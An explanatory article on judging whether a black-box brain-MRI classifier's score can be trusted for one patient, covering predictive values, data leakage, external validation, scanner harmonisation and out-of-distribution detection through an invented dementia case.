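# Can a clinician trust a black-box neuroimaging classifier for an individual patient?

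## What does a neuroimaging classifier tell a clinician about one patient?

A neuroimaging classifier is a computer model that assigns a brain scan to a class, such as Alzheimer's disease or normal ageing, bleeding or no bleeding, or one type of tumour or another. Some classifiers return a diagnosis, while others return a prognosis, such as whether a patient with mild memory loss will go on to develop dementia. Most attach a score between 0 and 1 to the answer. Developers train the model on scans from patients whom doctors have already diagnosed, rather than writing rules for reading scans. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match those diagnoses.

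The research literature on these models is large and often reports high accuracy. Hafeez, Memon and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders*, reviewed work from 2017 to 2024 on brain MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) and found mostly studies of Alzheimer's disease and brain tumours, many with accuracies above 90%. Hospitals have been slower to adopt the models. Some radiologists already read head scans with commercial software that flags bleeding, so Hafeez and colleagues go too far when they write that no such system has entered standard practice. But the systematic review *Interpretable machine learning for dementia* also reports little clinical uptake, which it attributes largely to the difficulty of seeing how the models reach their answers.

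A clinician has to make a decision about one patient, but an accuracy figure describes how a classifier performs across a group. The example from here on is an invented patient, a 72-year-old woman with memory complaints. A community hospital scanned her on an older MRI machine, and she moved somewhat during the scan. The images show an old infarct, a patch of brain tissue that died when a stroke cut off its blood supply. The hospital's classifier returns a score of 0.87 for Alzheimer's disease, and her neurologist has to decide how much to rely on it.

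### From the scanner to the score

Each step that produces the score can alter it. The scanner records radio signals from hydrogen atoms in the head, and a computer turns them into a three-dimensional image made of small cubes called voxels. Software then prepares the image for the model (preprocessing). It evens out brightness, removes noise and often strips away the skull, eyes and neck, since tissue outside the brain can mislead the model.

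A study from a memory clinic in Rome shows the whole chain in a simple form. Vecchio, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating conversion from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer’s disease with structural MRI*, followed 104 patients whose memory was worse than their age would explain but who still managed everyday life. The aim was to predict from one scan who would meet the criteria for possible Alzheimer's disease a year later. Every patient lay in the same 3-tesla scanner, with cushions and tape to keep the head still. After denoising, a program divided each brain into regions, and a trained student checked the borders by eye and corrected them by hand for almost everyone. That gave 146 regional volumes per patient, which the researchers adjusted for head size. One algorithm picked out the seven most useful regions, and two others used those seven to sort patients into "will convert"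 and "will stay stable". Both reached an average accuracy of 86%. (Since 72 of the 104 stayed stable, calling everybody stable would have scored 69%.)

One of the two was a decision tree, a model that classifies using a series of yes-or-no questions. The first was whether the right entorhinal cortex, a region of the inner temporal lobe, was smaller than 1,286 cubic millimetres. A clinician can understand that question, check the measurement and dispute the cut-off.

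Many of the newer classifiers are neural networks, which work on the image itself and need no list of volumes. In the usual kind, a convolutional network, the first layer slides small grids of numbers called filters across the scan. At each position it multiplies filter and voxels together and adds up the result, which is large where the local pattern matches the filter. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, with steps in between that shrink the image, so that combinations of edges and textures gradually stand in for larger structures. The last layers reduce everything to one raw number per class. With two classes, *a* for Alzheimer's disease and *b* for no Alzheimer's disease, a standard formula turns the raw numbers into a score:

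score = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

A score of 0.87 means that *a* exceeds *b* by about 1.9. The software compares the score with a threshold, often 0.5, and reports "positive" if the score is higher. Developers can change the threshold. Lowering it catches more patients with the disease but also raises more false alarms. The formula guarantees only that the score falls between 0 and 1, so 0.87 does not necessarily mean an 87% chance of disease. To find out whether it does, someone has to measure the classifier's calibration, which is how closely its scores match the actual frequency of disease.

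Researchers call such a network a black box, although its developers can print out every number in it. There may be millions of these numbers, none corresponds to an anatomical idea, and the effect of each depends on the others. A single layer often has around a hundred filters, so anyone inspecting its work on one scan faces around a hundred intermediate images (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2023, *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*). Commercial secrecy can also make a simple model a black box to its user. Even a readable model does not explain everything. By Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues' caution, a region that the Rome decision tree leaves out may well be diseased, even though the model did not need it.

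### What group accuracy leaves open

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the classifier labels positive, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it labels negative. Both assume the true diagnosis is known, but the neurologist doesn't know it yet. She needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct, and the negative predictive value, which is the share of negative results that are correct.

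The positive and negative predictive values depend on how common the disease is among the people tested. Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity is used on 1,000 patients.

| | Half have the disease | A tenth have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| With / without the disease | 500 / 500 | 100 / 900 |
| True positives | 450 | 90 |
| False positives | 75 | 135 |
| Positive results that are right | 450 of 525 (86%) | 90 of 225 (40%) |
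| Negative results that are right | 425 of 475 (89%) | 765 of 775 (99%) |
| All results that are right | 87.5% | 85.5% |

Overall accuracy is nearly the same in both columns, but a positive result is less than half as likely to be correct in the second. This is because most people in the second column are healthy, and they account for more false positives than the sick minority does true positives.

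Both columns have some basis in practice. About half of the patients who visit a Dutch memory clinic are diagnosed with dementia, according to *Patients’ and care partners’ views on communicating the cause of dementia*. That figure includes every kind of dementia, so the share with Alzheimer's disease must be lower. For a prognostic question, the second column may be more realistic. Vecchio and colleagues cite a yearly conversion rate of 8 to 15% for patients like theirs, but 31% of their own sample converted within the year, so a positive result from their model would probably be right less often elsewhere.

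A positive result from this classifier is six times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it (90% against 15%), so it multiplies the odds of disease by six. If the neurologist had put her patient's chance of disease at 30% based on history and memory tests, a positive result raises the odds from 3:7 to 18:7, a probability of 72%.

Even this answer is too favorable to the classifier, because it treats every positive result alike, whether the score is 0.51 or 0.87. It also assumes that the 90% and 85% figures hold for people like her, which an average cannot show. If one in twenty of the test patients with Alzheimer's disease also had an old infarct, the model could miss all of them and still reach 90% by catching about 95% of the rest.

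Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read head CT scans with software that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for detecting bleeding. Only 12 agreed that its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. In their comments, many blamed calcium deposits, patient motion and streaks in the image. Del Gaizo and colleagues refer to an "accuracy paradox" from an earlier deployment, in which a tool with good test figures seems inaccurate to its users because bleeding is rare and most alerts are therefore false. The survey measured opinions and did not count errors, but these opinions are what one would expect when bleeding is rare.

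### Three questions about her scan

To get from the group to the patient, the neurologist needs answers to three further questions, and each could change what she does next.

The Rome study shows how easily a model could be unsuitable for a particular patient, scanner or clinical question. Vecchio and colleagues excluded patients whose MRI showed focal damage to brain tissue, which includes old infarcts, and dropped five more for severe motion and three for severe white-matter lesions. If the hospital's classifier came from a study like that, its accuracy figure would describe only patients without an infarct like hers. The neurologist would then do best to ignore the 0.87 and either repeat the scan on a better machine or continue the work-up without the classifier.

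Attribution means identifying which features of the scan drove the score. If it was shrinkage around the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, the result fits both Alzheimer's disease and her complaint, and a test for amyloid, the protein that builds up in the disease, is a sensible next step. If it was the infarct, the score of 0.87 may reflect an old stroke. Damage to blood vessels might explain her memory trouble on its own, and preventing another stroke becomes a higher priority. Motion during the scan could also have driven the score, because it blurs the border of the cortex and can make the tissue look thinner than it is.

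The last question is whether the system can signal that it may be wrong about this patient. A score of 0.87 could rest on hundreds of similar training cases or on almost none. If the system gave a credible warning, the neurologist would send the scan to a neuroradiologist and might be justified in waiting some months for a second scan. If it gave no warning, and the answers on suitability and attribution were good, the neurologist could reasonably give the result more weight.

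Answering one question well does not answer the others. Developers may have tested a model on a thousand patients with infarcts without learning what it responds to, and a map that highlights the hippocampus is not evidence that anyone tested the model on an old scanner.

### What clinicians ask for

In *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, Parsons, Buckley and colleagues (2026) interviewed patients, caregivers and 15 neurosurgeons in the United States who treat glioblastoma, the most aggressive brain tumour in adults. The interviewers described a model that predicts survival and daily functioning from functional MRI, a record of brain activity, and other health data. They said it predicted life expectancy with 90% accuracy. Thirteen of the 15 neurosurgeons had concerns about using it for prognosis, and ten worried about the quality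 and diversity of the data behind it. Neurosurgeons also asked about the patients for whom the model is wrong. One thought that even 130 patients could not cover the variety of the disease.

Another neurosurgeon described a young man with a tumour deep in the left side of the brain and every unfavourable marker. The surgeon supposed that an algorithm would have predicted three to eight months of survival and advised against surgery. The surgeon operated, and the man lived for more than two years. The surgeon feared a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a poor prognosis steers patients away from treatment and their early deaths then seem to confirm it. Nobody ran this man's case through a model, and some patients will outlive even a sound forecast. But the worry about self-fulfilling predictions is still valid, whatever a model would have predicted for him.

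The survey by Hafeez and colleagues provides much less evidence. They asked seven doctors in several countries whether AI could help them reach a diagnosis from images and whether explanations would make them more comfortable with it. Seven doctors are too few to show how common any view is. One answered no to both questions. Another wanted explanations like those a professor gives trainees, and a third wanted studies in different parts of the world because patterns of disease differ. A fourth welcomed explanations but noted that many neurological disorders look alike on a scan, so a diagnosis also requires the patient's history.

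Larger interview studies suggest that few clinicians want a detailed technical explanation of the algorithm. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich. Seventeen stressed accuracy and reliability, including consistent results across scanners. Nine wanted to know which patients the training data came from. Nine mentioned transparency, though most did not need full technical detail and compared the understanding they needed to their working knowledge of MRI physics. Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025), in *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, asked 20 neurologists, neurosurgeons and psychiatrists about brain-stimulation devices. Nine saw little value in technical specifications, and only three mentioned formal methods for ranking features.

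By contrast, in *Perceptions and knowledge of machine learning for paediatric related decision support*, a survey in the UK and Ireland, 56 of 65 emergency-care leaders agreed that trust depends on explainability. The difference may be partly due to method, since it is easy to agree with a statement in favour of explanations, while an open interview records what people think of unprompted. "Explainability" can also mean different things. The two memory-clinic neurologists who tried out a dementia classifier in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* wanted three to five key facts, which is much less than an account of how the network works.

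Clinicians also bring up uncertainty unprompted. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist says, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes how clinicians reacted when a system that estimates the risk of cerebral palsy from video gave a figure of 1%. They had reached the same conclusion, but the figure bothered them because "the machine seems very certain, while we are slightly worried". They then asked to see the evidence behind the estimate. The developers had expected them to want technical explanations, but found that they wanted to compare the evidence with their own reading.

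Clinicians most want an explanation when the algorithm disagrees with them. One of the glioblastoma surgeons would want to know the algorithm's reasons if it recommended something other than the surgeon's own plan, especially a more aggressive operation. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 33 of the 65 radiologists trusted the bleeding detector when it agreed with them, and two trusted it when it disagreed.

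## Was the model tested on patients and scans like this one?

A classifier's test results apply to a new patient only as far as she and her scan resemble those in the test. A clinician can check much of this without understanding the network. A good validation study, in which developers measure a finished model's accuracy, should report who took part, which machines scanned them, what question the model was tested on, and how doctors established the true diagnoses.

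### What to compare

Age matters because healthy brains shrink over time, so a hippocampus that is abnormally small at 60 may be normal at 80. Sex matters because head size differs on average between men and women. Training data with few patients of a given ancestry also gives a model little information about how their brains and illnesses vary, or how ill they tend to be when they reach a clinic.

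Research participants differ from clinic patients most sharply in their other illnesses. Many dementia classifiers were trained on scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large North American project that shares its scans with researchers. According to *Applying Automated MR-Based Diagnostic Methods to the Memory Clinic*, ADNI recruited people typical of clinical trials rather than routine care. It excluded people with conditions that change the brain's structure, such as stroke, Parkinson's disease or shrinkage from alcohol abuse, and people whose poor memory had another cause, such as depression. Memory clinics often see such patients. ADNI would probably have excluded the 72-year-old woman with the old infarct.

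The scanner and the sequence also need checking. A sequence is the programme of radio pulses that determines which tissues look bright. Most dementia classifiers use T1-weighted images, which distinguish grey matter from white matter well. Such a classifier may never have been trained on images from another sequence, or on T1-weighted images taken after an injection of contrast agent.

*Machine learning of neuroimaging to diagnose cognitive impairment and dementia* (2018) reviewed 111 studies published between 2006 and 2016, most of which separated patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy volunteers. Accuracy was highest on that task and poor when the models also had to recognise mild cognitive impairment, the stage between normal ageing and dementia, or predict which patients at that stage would get worse. Combining several types of data improved accuracy, but larger samples and different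 algorithms did not. This is what one would expect if accuracy depends on which patients are being compared. People with established Alzheimer's disease have usually lost a good deal of brain tissue and healthy volunteers have not, so the two groups overlap little. Neurologists seldom need help telling these groups apart, and this design leaves out the people in between, for whom they do need help.

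Readers can easily overlook how a study established the true diagnosis. Scarpazza, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Translating research findings into clinical practice*, reviewed eight software tools that report on individual brain scans. The developers of several tools had compared the software's measurements with outlines that experts drew by hand. One such study of NeuroQuant, a product that measures brain regions, used 20 healthy people and 20 with probable Alzheimer's disease. This comparison can show that the software measures a hippocampus correctly, but not that a small hippocampus means Alzheimer's disease in a particular patient. A study of software from Jung Diagnostics came closer to the neurologist's problem because it used the clinical diagnosis as the standard and included 35 patients with dementias other than Alzheimer's disease.

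Clinical diagnoses can be wrong, particularly without an amyloid test or an autopsy. And if the doctors who made the diagnosis had looked at the same MRI, agreement with their reading of it counts toward the classifier's measured accuracy.

### When the test patients were in the training data

A validation study can match the patient in every respect and still mislead if information about the test cases reached the model during training, a problem called data leakage. The crudest form occurs when slices from the same scan are used for both training and testing. If a developer pools the slices from all patients, shuffles them, and sets a fifth aside for testing, nearly every brain in the test set will have neighbouring slices in the training set. The network can then score well by recognising individual brains and recalling their labels, without having learned anything about the disease. Scans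 of one person from different years cause the same problem if they are split between the two sets.

Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks for classification of Alzheimer’s disease*, looked for leakage in 32 studies published up to January 2019. They found it clearly in six. In ten more they could not rule it out, because the description of the method was too thin. Besides wrongly split scans, they found three other routes:

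- Some developers selected features or generated altered copies of the scans before setting the test cases aside.
- Some started from a network that an earlier task had already trained on people who later appeared in the test.
- Some had no separate test set and used the same cases to tune the model and to report its accuracy.

In studies where Wen and colleagues detected no leakage, accuracy in separating Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing ranged from 76 to 91%. Several of the doubtful studies reported 98 to 100%. Two other teams reran the public code of one study that claimed 99%, and both got 82%.

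Wen and colleagues then introduced a data leak on purpose. They trained a network on single slices, once with each patient's slices all on one side of the split and once with the slices shuffled, so that one patient's slices could land on both sides. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.50. The version without the leak scored 0.79 during development and 0.76 on ADNI patients it had never seen. The version with the leak scored 1.00 during development and 0.75 on the unseen patients, so the leak raised the development score by 21 points without improving performance on new patients.

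These were early networks, and the share of faulty studies may well have fallen since. A reader can still check in a minute whether a paper says the developers split the data by patient before any other processing. An accuracy near 100% on a hard clinical task is a reason to check more carefully.

### From one research cohort to another

Unseen patients from ADNI still come from the same study as the training patients. External validation means testing on people from sites that contributed nothing to the training. Wen and colleagues did this with AIBL, an Australian study of ageing, and OASIS, a set of American research scans. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of their models, all trained on ADNI. The support vector machine is an older, simpler type of classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of measurements.

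| Model | During development | Unseen ADNI patients | AIBL | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alzheimer's disease or healthy?* | | | | |
| Network reading the whole brain | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Network reading the area of the hippocampus | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Slice network with deliberate leakage | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
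| *Will mild impairment become Alzheimer's disease?* | | | | |
| Network reading the whole brain | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Support vector machine | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 | not tested |

On the diagnostic task, the properly validated models lost little or nothing on the Australian data and 17 to 20 points on OASIS. Wen and colleagues conclude that the models carry over to similar populations, but not to datasets with different entry criteria or demographics. The support vector machine's performance fell as much as the networks' did, so a simpler model would not have avoided the problem. On the prognostic task, the whole-brain network did no better than chance on the Australian data, although the same network design had carried over well for diagnosis. Evidence that a model works for one clinical question is therefore poor evidence that a similar model works for another.

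The fall in scores on OASIS is more worrying for an individual patient because its size varied with small differences in training. Wen and colleagues trained each model five times, on slightly different portions of the data. One set of five whole-brain networks scored similarly on unseen ADNI patients, between 0.79 and 0.85, but ranged from 0.59 to 0.72 on OASIS. Nobody could have told from the ADNI results which of the five would do best on OASIS.

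*The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* recommends testing a model on several external cohorts, since a single one can give the wrong impression. A developer who had tested only on AIBL, for example, could have reported that the model generalizes well. In the same study, adding training data from a wider range of scanners and protocols improved performance on unfamiliar scans.

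External testing is still not routine. *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline* (2026) says that researchers often do not evaluate whether such predictions generalize to independent cohorts, even though their practical value depends on it.

### From research cohorts to hospital scans

OASIS and AIBL are both research collections, with volunteers and planned scans, so the step to ordinary hospital care is larger. *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* (2023) compared classifiers' performance on ADNI with their performance on scans from a data warehouse that covers 39 hospitals in the Paris area. Balanced accuracy was considerably lower on the hospital scans. Image quality and the injection of contrast agent had inflated even this lower figure by more than 17 percentage points, and once the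 researchers removed those influences, performance was very poor.

As an invented example, suppose that 80% of scans from patients with dementia are blurred, because confused people find it hard to lie still, and that 40% of other scans are blurred. A program that only detects blur would then have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 60% and a balanced accuracy of 0.70. A network trained on such scans can also learn to rely on blur. It would still score 0.70 in any test with the same imbalance, including a test on new patients from the same hospitals. The invented patient's movement could have raised her score in the same way.

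The Paris team could look for this because it had already graded the archive. *Contrast-enhanced to non-contrast-enhanced image translation to exploit a clinical data warehouse* describes the scheme, which grades each image from 0 to 2 separately for contrast, motion and noise. A single grade of 2 marks the image as low quality. "Some motion" is a 1 and "severe motion" a 2. The invented patient's scan would probably get a 1, which leaves it usable but not clean. Many research studies have no such scans because the researchers discarded the poorer images. Clinicians can interpret scans despite some of these flaws, but software may not be able to.

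Wrong labels may explain part of the fall in Paris. The researchers identified patients with dementia by diagnostic codes, which hospitals assign less carefully than research clinics make diagnoses. If a tenth of the labels in each group were wrong, and the errors were unrelated to what the scans look like, a model with a true balanced accuracy of 0.88 would appear to score about 0.80. Wrong labels are a less convincing explanation for a result as bad as "very poor", and they don't explain the 17 points that came from image quality and contrast agent.

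Routine scans can still be useful, though. *Predicting future dementia from routine clinical MRI* used scans from the British National Health Service to look for dementia up to five years before doctors first recorded it. The study compared 259 people who later developed dementia with 259 who did not, matched for age and sex. Matching prevents a model from scoring well merely by detecting who is older. It also means that half the sample later developed dementia, a far higher share than most clinics would see, so the study's positive predictive value would not apply there. The study used nested cross-validation, which tests the model on data kept out of its tuning. This guards against the missing test set that Wen and colleagues criticized, but it does not replace a test in another health system.

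### Scanner effects and attempts to remove them

Brightness in an ordinary MRI scan has no fixed unit. The same tissue can measure 300 on one machine and 900 on another, and the contrast between grey and white matter also varies with the magnet, the receiving coil, the sequence and the manufacturer's software. In an early experiment by Wen and colleagues, a whole-brain network scored 0.50 on the original images, no better than guessing. The same network scored 0.80 after they rescaled every image to values from 0 to 1. A hospital that prepares its images differently from the developer may therefore not get the tested accuracy, even with the same model.

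Rescaling removes only the simplest differences. For the others, researchers use harmonisation, which is meant to make scans or measurements from different machines comparable. Singh, Harrod and colleagues (2022), in *How Machine Learning is Powering Neuroimaging to Improve Brain Health*, distinguish three approaches. Software can convert an image into what another scanner would have produced. It can also convert all images into an intermediate form without scanner-specific information, then rebuild them from that. Or developers can train the classifier to rely on features that do not vary with the machine.

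ComBat, a statistical method that neuroimaging took over from genetics, works on measurements such as regional volumes. It treats each measurement as a sum:

measured volume = expected volume + scanner shift + scanner scale × personal difference

The expected volume comes from the person's age, sex and any other characteristics the researcher includes. The shift is the amount by which a machine reads too high or too low on average, and the scale describes whether it exaggerates or flattens the differences between people. ComBat estimates both from everyone scanned on that machine. Where there are few people, it steadies the estimates by borrowing information from the other regions of the brain. Then it reverses the effect:

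corrected volume = expected volume + (measured volume − expected volume − scanner shift) / scanner scale

Suppose the expected volume of the woman's right hippocampus is 3,000 cubic millimetres and the software measures 2,600. If the old scanner is known to lower measurements by 300 without changing their scale, the corrected volume is 2,900, so the scanner caused three quarters of the apparent shrinkage.

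The hospital can't work out the 300 from her scan alone, because the scan shows a shortfall of 400 without showing how much of it comes from the scanner. The hospital needs scans of other people on the same scanner. If healthy people of her age differ from one another by a standard deviation of 400, scans of 25 healthy volunteers would estimate the shift to within about 80 (400 divided by the square root of 25). A scan of one volunteer would estimate it only to within 400, which is useless.

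A community hospital seldom has scans of 25 healthy volunteers, but it does have an archive of patient scans. The brains in those scans are smaller than expected, partly because many of the patients are ill. If ComBat estimates the scanner's effect from these scans without the patients' diagnoses, it attributes some of the effects of illness to the scanner and removes them. Researchers avoid this by entering each person's diagnosis along with age and sex, but a neurologist can't do that for a new patient whose diagnosis is still unknown.

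Harmonisation can also cause leakage. If researchers harmonise the whole collection before splitting it into training and test sets, the test scans influence the training data. They then measure accuracy with all the new scans available in advance, whereas a clinic receives scans as patients arrive. In a more realistic test, researchers would estimate the correction for a new scanner from a small set of local reference scans and fix it before testing on patients. Even a good correction may need to be re-estimated after a scanner upgrade.

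### Models trained on a whole archive

If research cohorts are too clean, an obvious remedy is to train on all of a hospital's scans. The University of Michigan did this with Prima, using the brain MRI archive of its own health system. Prima is a foundation model, meaning that it learned from a very large and varied collection and can be used for many tasks, whereas older classifiers learned only one.

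Such training should help. A health system's archive includes scans of people with old infarcts or previous operations, scans of restless patients, and scans from ageing machines, roughly as often as they occur in practice. The invented patient therefore resembles far more people in the archive than in ADNI. *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* also found that training on a variety of scanners improved results on unfamiliar images.

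But one health system's archive reflects its own machines, its local population and its doctors' habits in deciding whom to scan. A test on next year's patients from the same hospitals would show that the model can handle messy, routine clinical data, but not that it would work at a community hospital elsewhere. Classifiers trained on scans from the 39 hospitals in Paris still learned to treat image quality as a sign of dementia, even though those scans were varied.

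A model is also limited by the labels it learned from, and how much depends on the disease. Nobody can re-diagnose a whole archive by hand, so developers usually take the labels from radiologists' written reports. This works tolerably well for bleeding, because a radiologist can see blood on a scan. Scarpazza and colleagues list a tool from the company Qure that learned from 291,732 head CT scans, and its developers checked it against medical reports. For Alzheimer's disease, a radiologist may report only that the brain has shrunk more than usual for the patient's age, and leave the cause to the neurologist. A model trained on such reports could become very good at detecting what radiologists notice and still add little on the clinician's question.

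In *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging*, Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed such models across medical imaging and found that classification accuracy often falls markedly on external data and that too few prospective studies measure outcomes. Their survey ranges well beyond the brain, so it cannot show how well a particular brain-MRI model would perform, but it does put the burden of proof on the developer. Training on the archive makes it more likely that the training data included a case like hers, but the hospital still needs to see results on data from elsewhere.

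### Accuracy by sex, age and ancestry

Developers can address some of the doubts about whether a tool suits a particular patient by reporting its accuracy separately for women and men, for age bands and for people of different ancestry. For some of the older tools in the review by Scarpazza and colleagues, there was little data for doing this. One study behind Quantib, a program that measures brain tissue, tested it on 59 healthy women, so the study did not examine how well it works in men. Most of the eight tools were trained and validated on a single collection of scans.

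Subgroups quickly become small when a study divides its patients by several characteristics. A test set of 1,000 people with Alzheimer's disease would be large for this field. If half are women, 40% are in their seventies, a tenth have an old infarct and a fifth were scanned on an older machine, and if these characteristics are unrelated, about four people share all of them with the invented patient. Four people are too few for a sensible estimate of accuracy, and so are ten. If the classifier detects the disease in nine of ten people, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it detects 90 of 100, the interval runs from 82% to 95%. To estimate a sensitivity of around 90% to within five percentage points, a developer needs about 140 people with the disease in that subgroup alone.

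Studies often report that accuracy "did not differ significantly" between groups. This is hard to interpret without the group sizes, because a study with a small group may have been unable to detect a difference. Testing many groups can also produce false differences. If a model is equally accurate in 20 independent subgroups, a developer who tests each one at the usual 5% level still has about a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference.

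Real differences in accuracy between subgroups can also have causes that the subgroup label doesn't show. If a study recruited most of its Black patients at one hospital with one old scanner, lower accuracy among them could come from the scanner, the stage of disease at which that hospital sees patients, or too few similar people in the training data. Each cause needs a different remedy, and only breaking down the results by hospital and by severity within the group can begin to tell them apart.

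### The patient against the validation study

Suppose the hospital's classifier is a network trained on ADNI data, and its developers tested it the way Wen and colleagues tested theirs. The neurologist can then compare her patient with the participants in that study, point by point.

| What to compare | The patient | The validation study | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Woman of 72 | Older adults of both sexes | Probably, but she needs the results for women in their seventies |
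| Ancestry | In her notes | Research volunteers | Unknown until the developer gives numbers and results |
| Other illnesses | Old infarct | ADNI excluded people with stroke | No |
| Scanner and sequence | Older machine in a community hospital | Scans taken to a research protocol | Not without a test on that type of machine |
| Image quality | Some movement | Such studies often drop poorer scans | Doubtful |
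| Clinical question | What is causing her memory complaints? | Alzheimer's disease or healthy? | No |
| True diagnosis | Not yet known; an amyloid test would help | Diagnosis by research clinicians | Only in part |

Some lines matter more than others, so adding up the matches would be a mistake. The patient's age and sex fit well enough, but her infarct and the clinical question each put her outside what the study measured. An infarct can destroy tissue, and the model may treat that loss as shrinkage. A model trained only on the labels "Alzheimer's disease" and "healthy" also has no category for a memory problem caused by damaged blood vessels. The score of 0.87 might still be right, but the neurologist can't tell from this study, because it didn't test the model's accuracy on patients like this one.

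In a better study, the developers might test the model on several hundred patients from community hospitals, many with old infarcts, and follow them until the diagnosis was clear. If they found a sensitivity of 85% among women in their seventies who had had a stroke, the neurologist could use that figure and the specificity for the same group to revise her estimate, as she would with any other test.

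That figure would still be an average over infarcts of different sizes and locations, and an infarct near the hippocampus could cause the model to misclassify a scan when one in the cerebellum would not. The study could divide the group again by infarct location, but each division leaves fewer patients and a wider margin of error, and the study would run out of patients long before it had narrowed the group to people just like her.

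## Can software detect a scan the model is not fit to judge?

A neuroimaging classifier returns a score for any image of the right size, even a scan of a heart. Before anyone relies on the score, software can look for out-of-distribution scans, which are too different from the training data for the model's tested accuracy to apply. Unlike a validation study, this check examines the 72-year-old woman's own scan.

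### Rules and image-quality scores

The simplest check reads the metadata stored with each image, which usually lists the sequence, magnet strength, slice thickness and any contrast agent. If a model was trained on T1-weighted images with one-millimetre slices, the developer can make the software reject everything else. Such rules are easy to understand, but the metadata may be incomplete or wrong, and each rule covers only a problem that somebody foresaw.

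Software can also measure image quality. One common measure, the signal-to-noise ratio, divides the average brightness of a patch of brain tissue by the variation in the air around the head, which should be evenly dark. If the tissue averages 600 and the air varies by 20, the ratio is 30. Software can also look for the faint copies of the head that movement often leaves in the air, but it must do so before preprocessing removes everything outside the brain. Developers can also train a separate network on scans that people have graded by eye, as the Paris team did with its archive. A quality score might well detect the invented patient's movement, but it would miss her infarct, because an infarct can appear in a sharp image.

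### Distance from the training cases

To catch unfamiliar content, developers can use the classifier's own network. Just before it computes the score, the network has reduced the scan to a list of numbers called features, often several hundred of them. These work like coordinates, so every scan is a point in a "feature space". The software stores the positions of the training cases and measures how far the new scan lies from them, often with the Mahalanobis distance:

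M(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

Here f(x) is the new scan's list of features and μ is the average list for one diagnosis. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The software calculates the distance for each diagnosis and keeps the smallest.

Suppose there are only two features, the volumes of the left and right hippocampus, and their correlation in the training cases is 0.8. If both of a patient's hippocampi are two standard deviations below average, her distance is 2.1. If only the left one is that small and the right one is average, which an infarct could cause, the distance is 3.3. The second distance is larger, even though only one measurement differs from the average, because few brains in the training data have one shrunken hippocampus and one normal one.

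The distance means little without the range of distances in the training data for comparison. If the two features follow a bell curve, 2.1 is larger than about 89% of the training distances and 3.3 is larger than about 99.6%. A cut-off at the 95th percentile would accept the first scan and flag the second, but it would also flag one in twenty suitable scans. Developers get a better estimate of the range from scans they kept out of training, because the network has adapted to its training scans and new ones tend to lie farther out.

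van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, make this comparison for a real patient. Their model uses two features of a CT scan to sort tumours of the thymus, a gland in the chest, into low and high risk. It learned from 100 patients. Their measure of distance simply adds up the differences on the two features. Within the low-risk training group, the median distance was 0.20, and three quarters of the distances were no more than 0.34. A new patient, a man of 67, lay 0.21 from the nearest low-risk case and 0.99 from the nearest high-risk one. The model called his tumour low-risk, and because 0.21 falls between the median and the 75% mark, the system added an amber light for caution. Anything above 0.34 would have been red. These cut-offs are strict, since about half of all cases just like the training cases would get amber or red. The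 man's doctors went ahead with treatment for his prostate cancer and chose to watch the thymic lesion, so there was no pathology result to show whether the caution was necessary.

A distance check can detect only differences that the network's features capture. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested such checks on several kinds of medical image. In surgical video, where the network had been trained to recognise instruments, even the best check had trouble detecting moderate smoke, probably because much of the smoke was away from the instruments. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) compared networks trained for four different tasks on fetal ultrasound. Checks built on the network trained to tell scanners apart were consistently the best at detecting changes in image characteristics. By the same reasoning, the features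 of a network trained only to separate Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing may contain little information about an infarct, so a distance check could miss it.

### Density and reconstruction

The Mahalanobis distance treats the training cases for each diagnosis as one smooth, oval cloud. Real cases may form clumps with gaps between them, and a scan in a gap can be close to the average without resembling any training case. Density models instead estimate how densely the training cases are packed around each point.

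Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, do this with a normalizing flow, a series of reversible steps that turns the irregular cloud of features into a standard bell-shaped one. The density at the new scan is then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

where x is the scan's list of features, z is the point where it lands in the standard cloud, and the last term corrects for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around it. The software flags scans with a low density. The classifier itself stays unchanged, which is useful when a hospital has bought an approved product and may not alter it.

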